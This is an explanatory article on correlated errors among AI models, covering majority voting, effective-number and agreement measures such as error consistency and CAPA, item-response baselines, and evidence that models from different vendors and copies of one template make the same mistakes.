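# Correlated errors across AI models, algorithmic monoculture, and what they mean for populations of copied minds

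## Why it matters whether errors are shared

Correlated errors are mistakes that two or more systems make on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Engineers have long worried about them because a spare component is of little use if it fails when the original does. The same concern now applies to artificial intelligence because organisations put one question to several AI models and take the majority answer, or use one model to check another's work. Many firms also screen job applicants using services from the same few suppliers. These arrangements rest on an assumption, usually unstated, about whether the models make mistakes on different cases.

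In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A language model takes in text and produces text; a classifier takes in a record, such as a CV, and assigns it to a category, such as "interview" or "reject". Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file can run the model on as many machines as they can pay for. The trained original is called the template, and each running instance is a copy. The organisation that builds and supplies a template is its vendor. One vendor may offer several templates, and two vendors may build theirs on the same underlying model, so counting vendors can give quite a different impression of how varied a population is than counting templates.

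The same vocabulary applies to digital minds, minds that run on a computer, whether trained AI systems or emulations of a human brain. (The term does not assume that they are conscious.) *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the moral claims such minds would have if they were mass-produced. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which an employer trains one brain emulation to do a job and then copies it a million times. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) calls a set of exact copies of one mind a "copy clan". Nobody has run an experiment on such a population, so any conclusion about its shared errors is an inference from present AI systems, software engineering and security.

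Deciding whether a model made an error requires a standard of correctness. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, and numerical estimates can be compared with the true figure. Hiring is harder because people disagree about who deserved the job, so *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) counts either a wrong classification or simply a rejection as a "failure", depending on the setting. Two models can both be wrong without making the same mistake. For multiple-choice questions that both models missed, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts how often they picked the same wrong option.

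### Five voters

Suppose five systems vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one system's mistake tells you nothing about whether another has made one, the majority is wrong only when three, four or all five err together:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or 0.86% of the time. Five mediocre voters have become one rather good one. If the five are identical, so that they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and four of the five have added nothing.

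Real systems fall somewhere between independent and fully shared errors. Suppose a common cause makes all five voters fail on 5% of questions, and on the rest they err independently, at a rate that keeps each voter's overall error rate at 10%. About half of each voter's mistakes are then shared. The majority is wrong 5.1% of the time, six times the rate under independence, almost entirely because of the common cause. Adding another hundred voters of the same sort would lower that rate to 5.0%, and adding more would not lower it further. The chance that all five fail at once changes even more, from one in 100,000 under independence to one in 20 with the common cause.

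According to the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), if every voter does better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority label of a hundred people. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict.

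Sharing errors changes how many copies are wrong at once, but not how often each copy is wrong. If a million copies answer the same question, each with a 10% chance of getting it wrong, and their errors are independent, about 100,000 of them will be wrong, give or take a few hundred. If the copies are identical, there is a 90% chance that none is wrong and a 10% chance that all million are. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so anyone who cares only about that average can ignore correlation. Correlation matters when a decision pools many answers, or when a million failures on one day do more damage than the same million spread over a year, as they would in a payment system.

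### Independent in which sense

"Independent" has two easily confused meanings, and copies of a model can be independent in one sense but far from it in the other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, distinguished the two using Fermi problems, which are questions whose answers one can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 openly available models.

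When the same model answers one question thirty times, its answers vary because language models choose their words partly at random. One answer's deviation from the model's own average has almost no correlation with the next one's, with measured values from −0.010 to +0.032. In that sense the copies are independent. But the model's average on the question may itself be far off, and every copy shares that error. Across the whole set of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Teams of thirty copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

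Redundancy requires errors to be independent across the whole range of cases, because the designer of a backup does not know in advance which case will come up. Correlated errors arise partly because some questions are harder than others. Explaining why models fail together therefore first requires an independence baseline, which is the amount of agreement to expect if the models erred separately, given their accuracy and perhaps the difficulty of the questions. But if every copy fails on the hard cases, the backup gives no protection on those cases, whatever the reason for the shared failure.

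### The part that averaging cannot remove

The same point has a general form that covers any number of systems and any degree of sharing. Let N systems each give a numerical answer, let the error of each have variance s² (the average squared distance from its mean), and let r be the mean correlation between the errors of two different systems. The variance of the average answer is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) covariances, which average r s². So the variance of the average is

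[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r s².

Averaging shrinks the first term on the right, which halves when the number of systems doubles. The second term, r s², does not depend on N. It vanishes when r = 0, so a large enough crowd can then be as accurate as one likes. For any positive r, adding systems cannot bring the total below r s², and the total approaches that limit quickly.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) checked the floor against the trades that seven language models chose in 64 constructed market scenarios. They first removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. The floor for an average over models was 0.010, so about half of the single-model variance would remain however many models were averaged.

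A more convenient way to express the loss is the effective number: how many fully independent systems would give the same averaging benefit as the N correlated ones. An average of n independent systems has variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Survey statisticians have long used this formula because people in the same household tend to answer alike, so interviewing a fifth member adds less information than interviewing a stranger. They call the denominator the design effect. As N grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/r.

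For ten systems with r = 0.68, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.68 = 7.12, and the effective number is about 1.4. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation between separate runs of the same model, averaged over four small models, on questions that offer one true and one false answer. The paper also tested whether adding more copies helps, using one of the four models to build artificial betting markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, and the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

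Other researchers have computed the same quantity for quite different tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies it to five models that sort software packages, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to ten models that judge other models' responses.

| Systems | N | Mean correlation r | Effective number | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
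| One model asked repeatedly, Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Different models, Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One model run repeatedly, true-or-false pairs (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Different models, true-or-false pairs (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Different models sorting software packages (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*) | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
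| Different models judging sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Different models judging responses (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks differ and r depends heavily on which questions are asked. Where a study had fewer distinct models than the N shown (fifteen for the Fermi problems, four for the true-or-false pairs), the figure is what the formula gives for N models. In the last row, even a correlation of 0.21 means that unanimity among ten judges is only as strong as evidence from three and a half independent judges. Treating the votes as ten independent observations would understate the variance of their average by a factor of 2.85.

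The effective number is limited because it describes averages. A majority vote depends on the full pattern of who fails with whom, and Begin and colleagues themselves treat the number as a proxy for what a market does. It is a worse guide to how often all the voters fail together. The five voters with a common cause have r of about 0.47 and hence an effective number of 1.7. A hypothetical group of 1.7 independent voters would all fail together about 2% of the time, but the five voters do so 5% of the time. The variance also excludes any bias that every system shares. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that their models all tended to overestimate on average, and pooling different models did not reduce that tendency.

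### Copies, cousins and unexplained resemblance

People speak of AI systems as being "all the same" when they may mean any of three situations, which call for different remedies.

Identical copies run the same weights. They differ only in what each has read since it started and in the random numbers used to choose its words, which is why the measured correlation between runs of one model is 0.68 or 0.91 rather than 1.

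Different models can also share components. Two companies may train on the same data or adapt the same base model. The component-sharing hypothesis of Bommasani and colleagues is that such systems will fail the same people. For example, Kim and colleagues compared two of Meta's models, one of which handles images as well as text. On the questions that both missed, the models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect if Meta had built the image model on a closely related text model.

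Some models make the same errors despite having no publicly known link. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Agreement so close to 100% suggests there may be an undisclosed one, so the pair is probably not the best example of unrelated models converging. Begin and colleagues measured a more typical 0.40 across four model families, which they tentatively attribute to knowledge that all such models share.

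Protecting against shared errors requires knowing why they are shared. If a second template is added, the copies are no longer all the same, but this helps much less if the new template contains the component that causes the failure. When the cause is unknown, switching to a different vendor doesn't guarantee protection.

### From crops to copied minds

The usual word for dependence on a single design is monoculture. It comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared living things with computers, which manufacturers produce as identical copies of one design. In his 2005 column *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer names Forrest as "probably" the first to use the word for computers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied it to the dominance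 of Microsoft's operating systems, and distinguished replication, which guards against random faults, from diversification, which guards against a flaw that all the machines share.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover systems that share components or are built in similar ways. They were thinking of hiring, where one vendor, HireVue, had 700 companies as customers in 2021.

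Polyculture is the opposite of monoculture, but writers define it differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines it as the use of different algorithms for different decisions of the same kind. Kim and colleagues reserve "complete polyculture" for decisions that are fully independent. These definitions are far apart, since ten firms can use ten different algorithms and still reject the same applicants. It seems safer to use "polyculture" to mean different algorithms, and to measure separately whether their errors are independent.

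Hedden and Raghavan also warn against relying on the analogy with agriculture to settle the matter, and they have a point. Uniformity has advantages. Forrest and colleagues, who argue against it, acknowledge that identical machines behave consistently and are easier to debug and maintain. Geer counts "embrace monoculture" as one of two coherent policies, because risk can be managed very consistently when everything is alike. The analogy can also understate the danger. A column in Communications of the ACM observed that a disease finds its hosts at random, whereas an attacker has more reason to target a design that everyone uses.

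So does adding templates, or vendors, to a population of copied minds add protection? The variance formula gives the question a sharper form. Take a very large population divided equally among K templates. Let r₁ be the correlation between the errors of two copies of one template, and r₂ the correlation between copies of different templates. Two copies picked at random share a template with probability 1/K, so the floor, as a fraction of s², is

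r₁/K + (1 − 1/K)r₂.

With the values that Begin and colleagues found, 0.68 and 0.40, a single template gives an effective number of about 1.5, however many copies there are. Two templates give 1.9, four give 2.1, and the number never exceeds 2.5, however many templates are added. If r₂ were zero, two templates would give 2.9, and each further one would add about 1.5, without limit. The benefit of adding templates therefore depends mainly on r₂, which nobody has measured for digital minds; the 0.40 comes from small language models answering short factual questions. By this calculation, a new vendor helps only to the extent that its template has a lower r₂ than another template from the old vendor would.

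## How shared errors are measured

How much a second template adds depends on how often it errs on the same cases as the first. Counting how often two models agree on the same questions is a poor way to measure this, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. Ranking pairs of models by raw agreement would mostly rank them by accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models that are each right half the time match on only 50%.

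The usual correction subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Survey researchers call this form kappa and use it to compare people who classify the same items. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The measures below differ in what they count as agreement and in how they define chance agreement.

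### One pair of models, three scores

Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the other 20. On 6 of the 10 questions that both miss, they choose the same wrong option. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same question about 4 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), so they fail together 2.5 times as often as expected. Bommasani and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to measure outcome homogenization.

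Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether image-recognition networks go about their task as people do. Two systems that use the same strategy should stumble on the same pictures. Error consistency takes account only of whether each answer is right or wrong, so "agreement" means both right or both wrong. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

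expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

In the example, the observed agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the score is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. For comparison, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People scored 0.331 with one another but only 0.068 with ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with a second network that its designers had modelled on the brain.

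The lowest possible score is often well above −1. Two models with 80% accuracy must both be right on at least 60 of 100 questions, so their score is −0.25 even if their errors never coincide. In small samples, independent models will often score somewhat above or below 0 by luck. Geirhos and colleagues worked out the range to expect by simulating 100,000 experiments, because the original formula for kappa's margin of error is wrong, though many publications still use it.

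Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. This is reasonable for a backup, which has failed whichever wrong answer it gives, but less reasonable for a vote, where two identical wrong answers can win and two different ones may split the vote.

Kim and colleagues set aside every question that either model got right. On the questions that remain,

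observed agreement = the share on which both models chose the same option

expected agreement = the average of 1/(K − 1),

where K is the number of options, of which K − 1 are wrong. In the example the observed figure is 6/10 = 0.60 and the expected one is 1/3. Kim and colleagues compare the two figures directly. Put through the kappa formula, they give a score of 0.40. The expected figure changes with the test: on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where over 80% of questions have ten options, it is 0.127. The observed rates there and on a second leaderboard were far higher than chance.

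Leaving out correct answers keeps accuracy from inflating the result, but it discards how often the models fail together. If the two models had missed only four questions in common, as independence predicts, and had chosen the same wrong option on the same share of them, this measure would still be 0.60, although error consistency would be 0. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no decisions, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. For CVs, which the models rated on a numerical scale, Kim and colleagues instead took the difference between each model's rating and a person's, and calculated how strongly those differences correlated between models.

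The third measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It counts two models as agreeing when they choose the same option, right or wrong, so it includes correct answers but separates different mistakes. The expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(K − 1).

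The two models chose the same option on 70 + 6 = 76 questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so the CAPA score is 0.107/0.347 = 0.31. CAPA would be 0.42 if the models had made the same mistake on all ten questions that both missed, and 0.13 if they had never made the same mistake. Error consistency would be 0.375 in both cases.

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Observed | Expected | Score |
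|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (Geirhos and colleagues) | Both right, or both wrong in any way | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Agreement when both err (Kim and colleagues) | The same wrong option, among questions both missed | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | The same option, right or wrong | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

### What CAPA does with uncertainty

So far the example has treated each model as fully committed to one option. A language model in fact gives every option a probability, and CAPA uses those probabilities where they are available. Its observed agreement is then the average, over all questions, of

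p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …

with one term for each option. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random, one from each model, would match. In the expected agreement, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option takes the place of its accuracy.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the difference between error consistency and CAPA with a pair of two-option questions. One model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answers are A and then B. Both models favour A both times, so both are right on the first question and wrong on the second, and their error consistency is a perfect 1. CAPA's observed agreement is only 0.61, against an expected 0.505, which gives a score of 0.21.

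By the same arithmetic, the first model in that illustration and an exact copy of it have a CAPA of only 0.49, because two random draws from an unsure model often differ. Goel and colleagues note that their measure never quite reaches 1 and do not regard this as a problem. It probably isn't one for their purpose, which is to compare what models do. But a moderate CAPA is not evidence that two systems come from different templates.

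CAPA extends to more than two models by averaging the observed and expected agreement over all pairs. Like the effective number, an average over pairs is a poor guide to how often the whole group fails at once.

### Tempting wrong answers

Kim's measure and CAPA both calculate expected agreement by assuming that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. This assumption can fail because test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some may be more tempting than others. Suppose that one wrong option on each question in the example attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers, and the other two split the rest equally. Two independent models would then make the same mistake on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both miss. That accounts for almost all of the observed 60%, whereas assuming equally likely wrong answers gives an expected agreement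 of only 33%.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replace the assumption with an estimate. Their main subject is a compression-based measure of diversity, but to test it they needed a fair count of shared mistakes among 38 models. For each pair, they looked at how often the other 36 models, when wrong, chose the same wrong option on a given question. If w₁ and w₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the average of that figure over the questions, the agreement they expect of an independent pair is

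w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂) × h.

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one of them is. It corrects for tempting options, but it still treats a model as equally likely to err on every question, even though some questions are harder than others.

### The objection from difficulty

The 100 questions in the example might consist of 60 easy ones that both models always get right and 40 hard ones that each model has a 50% chance of getting right, independently of the other. Both models would then be right on 60 + 10 = 70 questions, both wrong on 10, and divided on 20. These are the results that gave an error consistency of 0.375, so two models can get that score even if they have nothing in common except the test.

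In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan turn this into a general challenge. To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to choose an independence baseline, and Jo and colleagues argue that this choice can decide the result. (Garg is also one of the researchers behind Kim's measure, so the challenge comes partly from inside the field.) Their own baseline comes from item response theory, a method from psychometrics that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

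probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the ability of the model, d is higher for easier questions, and a is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. Once ability and difficulty are fixed, the baseline assumes that the models answer independently.

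The next step is to compare each answer with its prediction. If a model had a predicted 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the difference is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 if it was right and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 if it was wrong. When two models' differences tend to be positive on the same questions and negative on the same others, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain. Jo and colleagues define excess correlation, or monoculture, as the correlation between these differences.

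Jo and colleagues' first experiment used published results for 72 language models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and for 451 models on 11,994 harder questions from Hugging Face. They calculated the excess correlation under four baselines: Kim's, Goel's, an item response model in which every question had the same difficulty, and one in which difficulty could vary. Models appeared strongly correlated under the first three, but most of that correlation disappeared under the fourth, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They fitted the item response model to each answer option separately, so that the baseline could also account for wrong answers that many models choose, but the results were much the same when they scored answers only as right or wrong.

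Goel and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found roughly the same average CAPA at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise among the hardest questions. But they were asking a narrower question, whether difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Sorting by difficulty also doesn't remove tempting wrong options, which could keep CAPA above 0 in every group. The two results may therefore be compatible, but Goel's check does not answer Jo's objection.

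A faulty answer key can also make unrelated models appear to share errors, because every model that answers a mislabelled question correctly counts as making the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the key to their estimation problems and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so a bad key was not the main source of the shared errors. They say their correlations still cannot show whether the shared errors come from knowledge the models picked up from similar text or from properties of the questions themselves.

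### Difficult for whom

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the full item response baseline and changed which models were in the pool. The results make it much harder to defend the obvious conclusion from the first experiment, that the models weren't a monoculture and that earlier researchers had mistaken hard questions for shared flaws.

They began with only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to resemble one another, and found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other developers, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They then did the same with 57 small models they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and on their own the forests seemed uncorrelated. Correlation among the forests appeared when they added the other 2 logistic regressions and 15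 neural networks, and then 25 artificial models that gave correct answers at random.

This happens because the statistical fit estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers. When a pool contains only near-identical models, a question that defeats one of them defeats nearly all of them, so the fit rates it as extremely hard. It rates a question they all get right as extremely easy. These ratings explain most of the agreement between the models, which leaves little to count as excess. We can tell that the difficulty was particular to the group only when a different sort of model answers the hard question correctly. Jo and colleagues say that measuring monoculture is hard precisely when there is one. They also prove that the fitted abilities and difficulties become more stable as the models and questions become more varied.

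Jo and colleagues do not discuss the extreme case, copies of a single template. All the copies would find the same questions hard, so the procedure would presumably give an excess correlation close to zero, however damaging their shared failures were. The repeated answers that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected from each model fit this pattern, because they were nearly independent on any one question but shared most of their error. Measuring how far a population of copied minds shares its errors would require minds from other templates, or people, to attempt the same tasks.

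### A baseline that explains everything

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich baseline explains away any pattern of agreement, so using the richest baseline available cannot settle the matter. The proof gives each question a hidden label that lists which models will get it right. With two models there are four possible labels, which in the example would cover 70, 10, 10 and 10 questions. Once the label is known, each model's result is certain, so knowing how one model did adds no information about the other. The models are therefore independent given the label, and the labels reproduce the data exactly. With m models, 2ᵐ labels are always enough.

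No researcher would use such a baseline, because it only relabels the data. But many baselines lie between assuming equal difficulty and labeling every pattern, and the more detailed ones leave less correlation to explain. For example, an item response model can give each AI model several abilities instead of one, so that some are better at mathematics and others at reading. A second theorem shows that excess correlation shrinks to zero as the baseline approaches a perfect fit to the data. Jo and colleagues confirmed this on both leaderboards, where excess correlation fell toward zero as they raised the number of abilities from 1 to 64.

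Researchers therefore cannot choose the baseline from the data alone. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, what a baseline may account for. For example, a researcher testing whether shared training data makes models fail together should not use a baseline flexible enough to treat the effects of that data as an "ability". Jo and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines and a varied set of models, and investigating any disagreement among the results.

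Following their own advice, Jo and colleagues gave each model two ability scores and looked at how the models spread out. On HELM the two abilities collapsed into one, which closely followed overall accuracy. They conclude that HELM cannot settle the question, since its models may be independent or may be too alike for the test to work. On Hugging Face the models formed two clusters. Differences in subject knowledge did not explain these clusters, which corresponded better to the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues argue that a baseline should not explain away this pattern, and conclude that some monoculture exists there. Citing the paper as evidence that models do not share errors would therefore misread it.

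### Why a backup fails either way

None of this changes how often two models are wrong at the same time. In the example, a model and its backup both fail on 10 questions in 100, whether the cause is a hard question or a shared flaw. Jo and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows from the definitions and limits what their challenge can show. The right figure for judging a backup is the rate at which all the models fail on the same case. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, call this the conjunctive error, and counting it requires no adjustment for difficulty.

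*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 language models with human labels on three sets of language-reasoning questions. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one. The paper notes that differences in question difficulty could also have produced the clustering. Whatever the cause, a system that needed at least one of the 32 models to match the human label would have failed on those 50 questions.

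The cause does matter for predicting how a larger group of models would perform. In the example, the shared errors could come from hard questions. They could also come from a shared flaw that makes both models fail on 8.6% of questions, with each model erring independently 12.5% of the time on the rest. Either way, each model is wrong on 20% of questions and both are wrong on 10%, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations by counting the pair's right and wrong answers. The explanations give very different forecasts for a team of five such models.

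| Explanation | One model wrong | Two given models both wrong | All five wrong | At least three of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 40% of questions are hard for every model | 20% | 10% | 1.25% | 20% |
| Every model has the same flaw | 20% | 10% | 8.6% | 10% |

If some questions are hard in the sense assumed here, a majority vote gains nothing from five models, because on those questions the majority is as likely to be wrong as any single model. Five models are still useful if one correct answer is enough and someone can recognise it, as when a program can be checked with tests. If the models share a flaw, voting halves the error rate and then stops helping, and the chance that all five fail is barely lower than the chance that two both fail. Only adding a model without the flaw would lower it further. An item response fit to these five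 models would make the 8.6% of questions affected by the flaw look very hard, so testing a model built differently on those questions is the way to find out whether they are hard or the five models share a flaw.

Cohen and colleagues make a related distinction for classifiers that different firms train on the same dataset. If a case goes wrong only under some of the random choices made in training, such as a model's starting weights, retraining with new choices gives each firm a separate chance of getting it right. If the dataset is unrepresentative for that case, nearly every training run fails on it, and the remedy is more data. Their example is a rare group of qualified people who are missing from the dataset by chance, so every firm's classifier rejects them. If the group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, a dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of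 its members. Cutting that chance to 0.1% takes about 7,000 records. Cohen and colleagues observe that if every training run fails on a case whatever sample it gets, no procedure can make joint failure unlikely without additional information.

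## Evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly found that models from different companies share far more mistakes than independent models would, even though developers write their own code and keep much of their training data secret. Switching to another company's model therefore may not avoid the first one's flaws. How many more mistakes they share is less certain, because some of the best-known figures also reflect errors in the tests themselves.

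### Two leaderboards and a stack of CVs

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers already published on two public leaderboards. HELM's data covered 71 models from 15 companies and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The newest models dated from late 2024, when leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

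When two models on HELM both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. How much of this agreement counts as excess depends on the baseline used for independent errors, and the choice of baseline is disputed.

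The Hugging Face result is weaker evidence about separate companies than its size suggests, because anyone can upload a model there and many of the 349 are modified versions of a few open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Kim and colleagues took at most five models from any one person who modified them, but two people can modify the same original. HELM mostly lists models that companies released themselves, so its 60% is a better guide to whether a buyer who switches vendors will get different mistakes.

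Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies do a task closer to ordinary work, rating how well each of 60 CVs suited each of 30 jobs. They also rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, errors measured against those hand ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation would appear even between unrelated models, because all the models are compared with the same human ratings. If the person rated a CV too harshly, all 20 models will seem too generous to it.

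### Which pairs share the most errors

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a pair of models was associated with agreement, holding the other features fixed. When both models were wrong, being from the same company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement on HELM and 6.6 points more on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture, the broad design of the network, was associated with another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that recorded it. Models of similar size also agreed more. For the CVs, the same-company effect was small enough to be chance.

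On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the company did. The table gives the agreement that the regressions predict between two models that differ in both company and architecture. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy on that leaderboard.

| Pair | HELM, of questions both missed | Hugging Face, of questions both missed | HELM, of questions either missed | Hugging Face, of questions either missed |
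|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 52% | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| One weak, one strong | 58% | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| Two strong models | 74% | 45% | 32% | 26% |

The last two columns count the same shared wrong answers as a fraction of all questions that at least one of the models missed. By that count, two strong models on Hugging Face overlap no more than two weak ones, and only pairs of one strong and one weak model differ. This weakens the case that errors are more closely shared as accuracy rises, but doesn't remove it, because the overlap expected by chance falls as models improve. If two independent models each miss 60% of questions, they will both miss 43% of the questions that at least one of them misses. If each misses 40%, the figure is 25%. Steady overlap therefore still suggests that more accurate models share errors more closely.

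The regression's margins of error are probably too narrow, since the 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models and each model appears in 348 of them.

Goel and colleagues found a clearer trend with CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. They sorted 130 models that developers had officially released on the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Then they compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers, so the result could not come from models sharing a developer or differing greatly in ability. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models with extra training in following instructions.

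Both papers draw on the Hugging Face leaderboard, use many of the same questions, and cover models from the same period, so they aren't two independent confirmations.

### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty answer keys alone could make more accurate models appear to share more of their mistakes. Suppose that 5% of four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, close to the share that Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged in their own test. Suppose also that two models err independently and pick at random among the wrong options when they do. If each model answers half the questions correctly, the two will give the same answer on 35% of the questions that both appear to miss, barely above the 33% expected by chance. The figure rises to 55% if each answers 80% correctly, and to 78% if each answers 90% correctly. In the 90% case, most of the questions that both models appear to miss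 are ones that both got right.

Neither Kim's measure nor CAPA corrects for faulty answer keys. Faulty keys should matter most on easier questions, and Kim's accuracy effect was largest on HELM, whose questions are easier. But real convergence could produce the same pattern, and telling the two apart requires checking the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on graduate-level science questions, includes an example of the problem. The models were all highly confident in some of the wrong answers they shared. On one question, the key gave B and every model answered D.

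The format of a test can also create agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' results was a preference for particular letters, regardless of the answers beside them. Little of this pattern remained without one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably doesn't explain agreement among the strongest models, though it could inflate measured agreement among weak ones.

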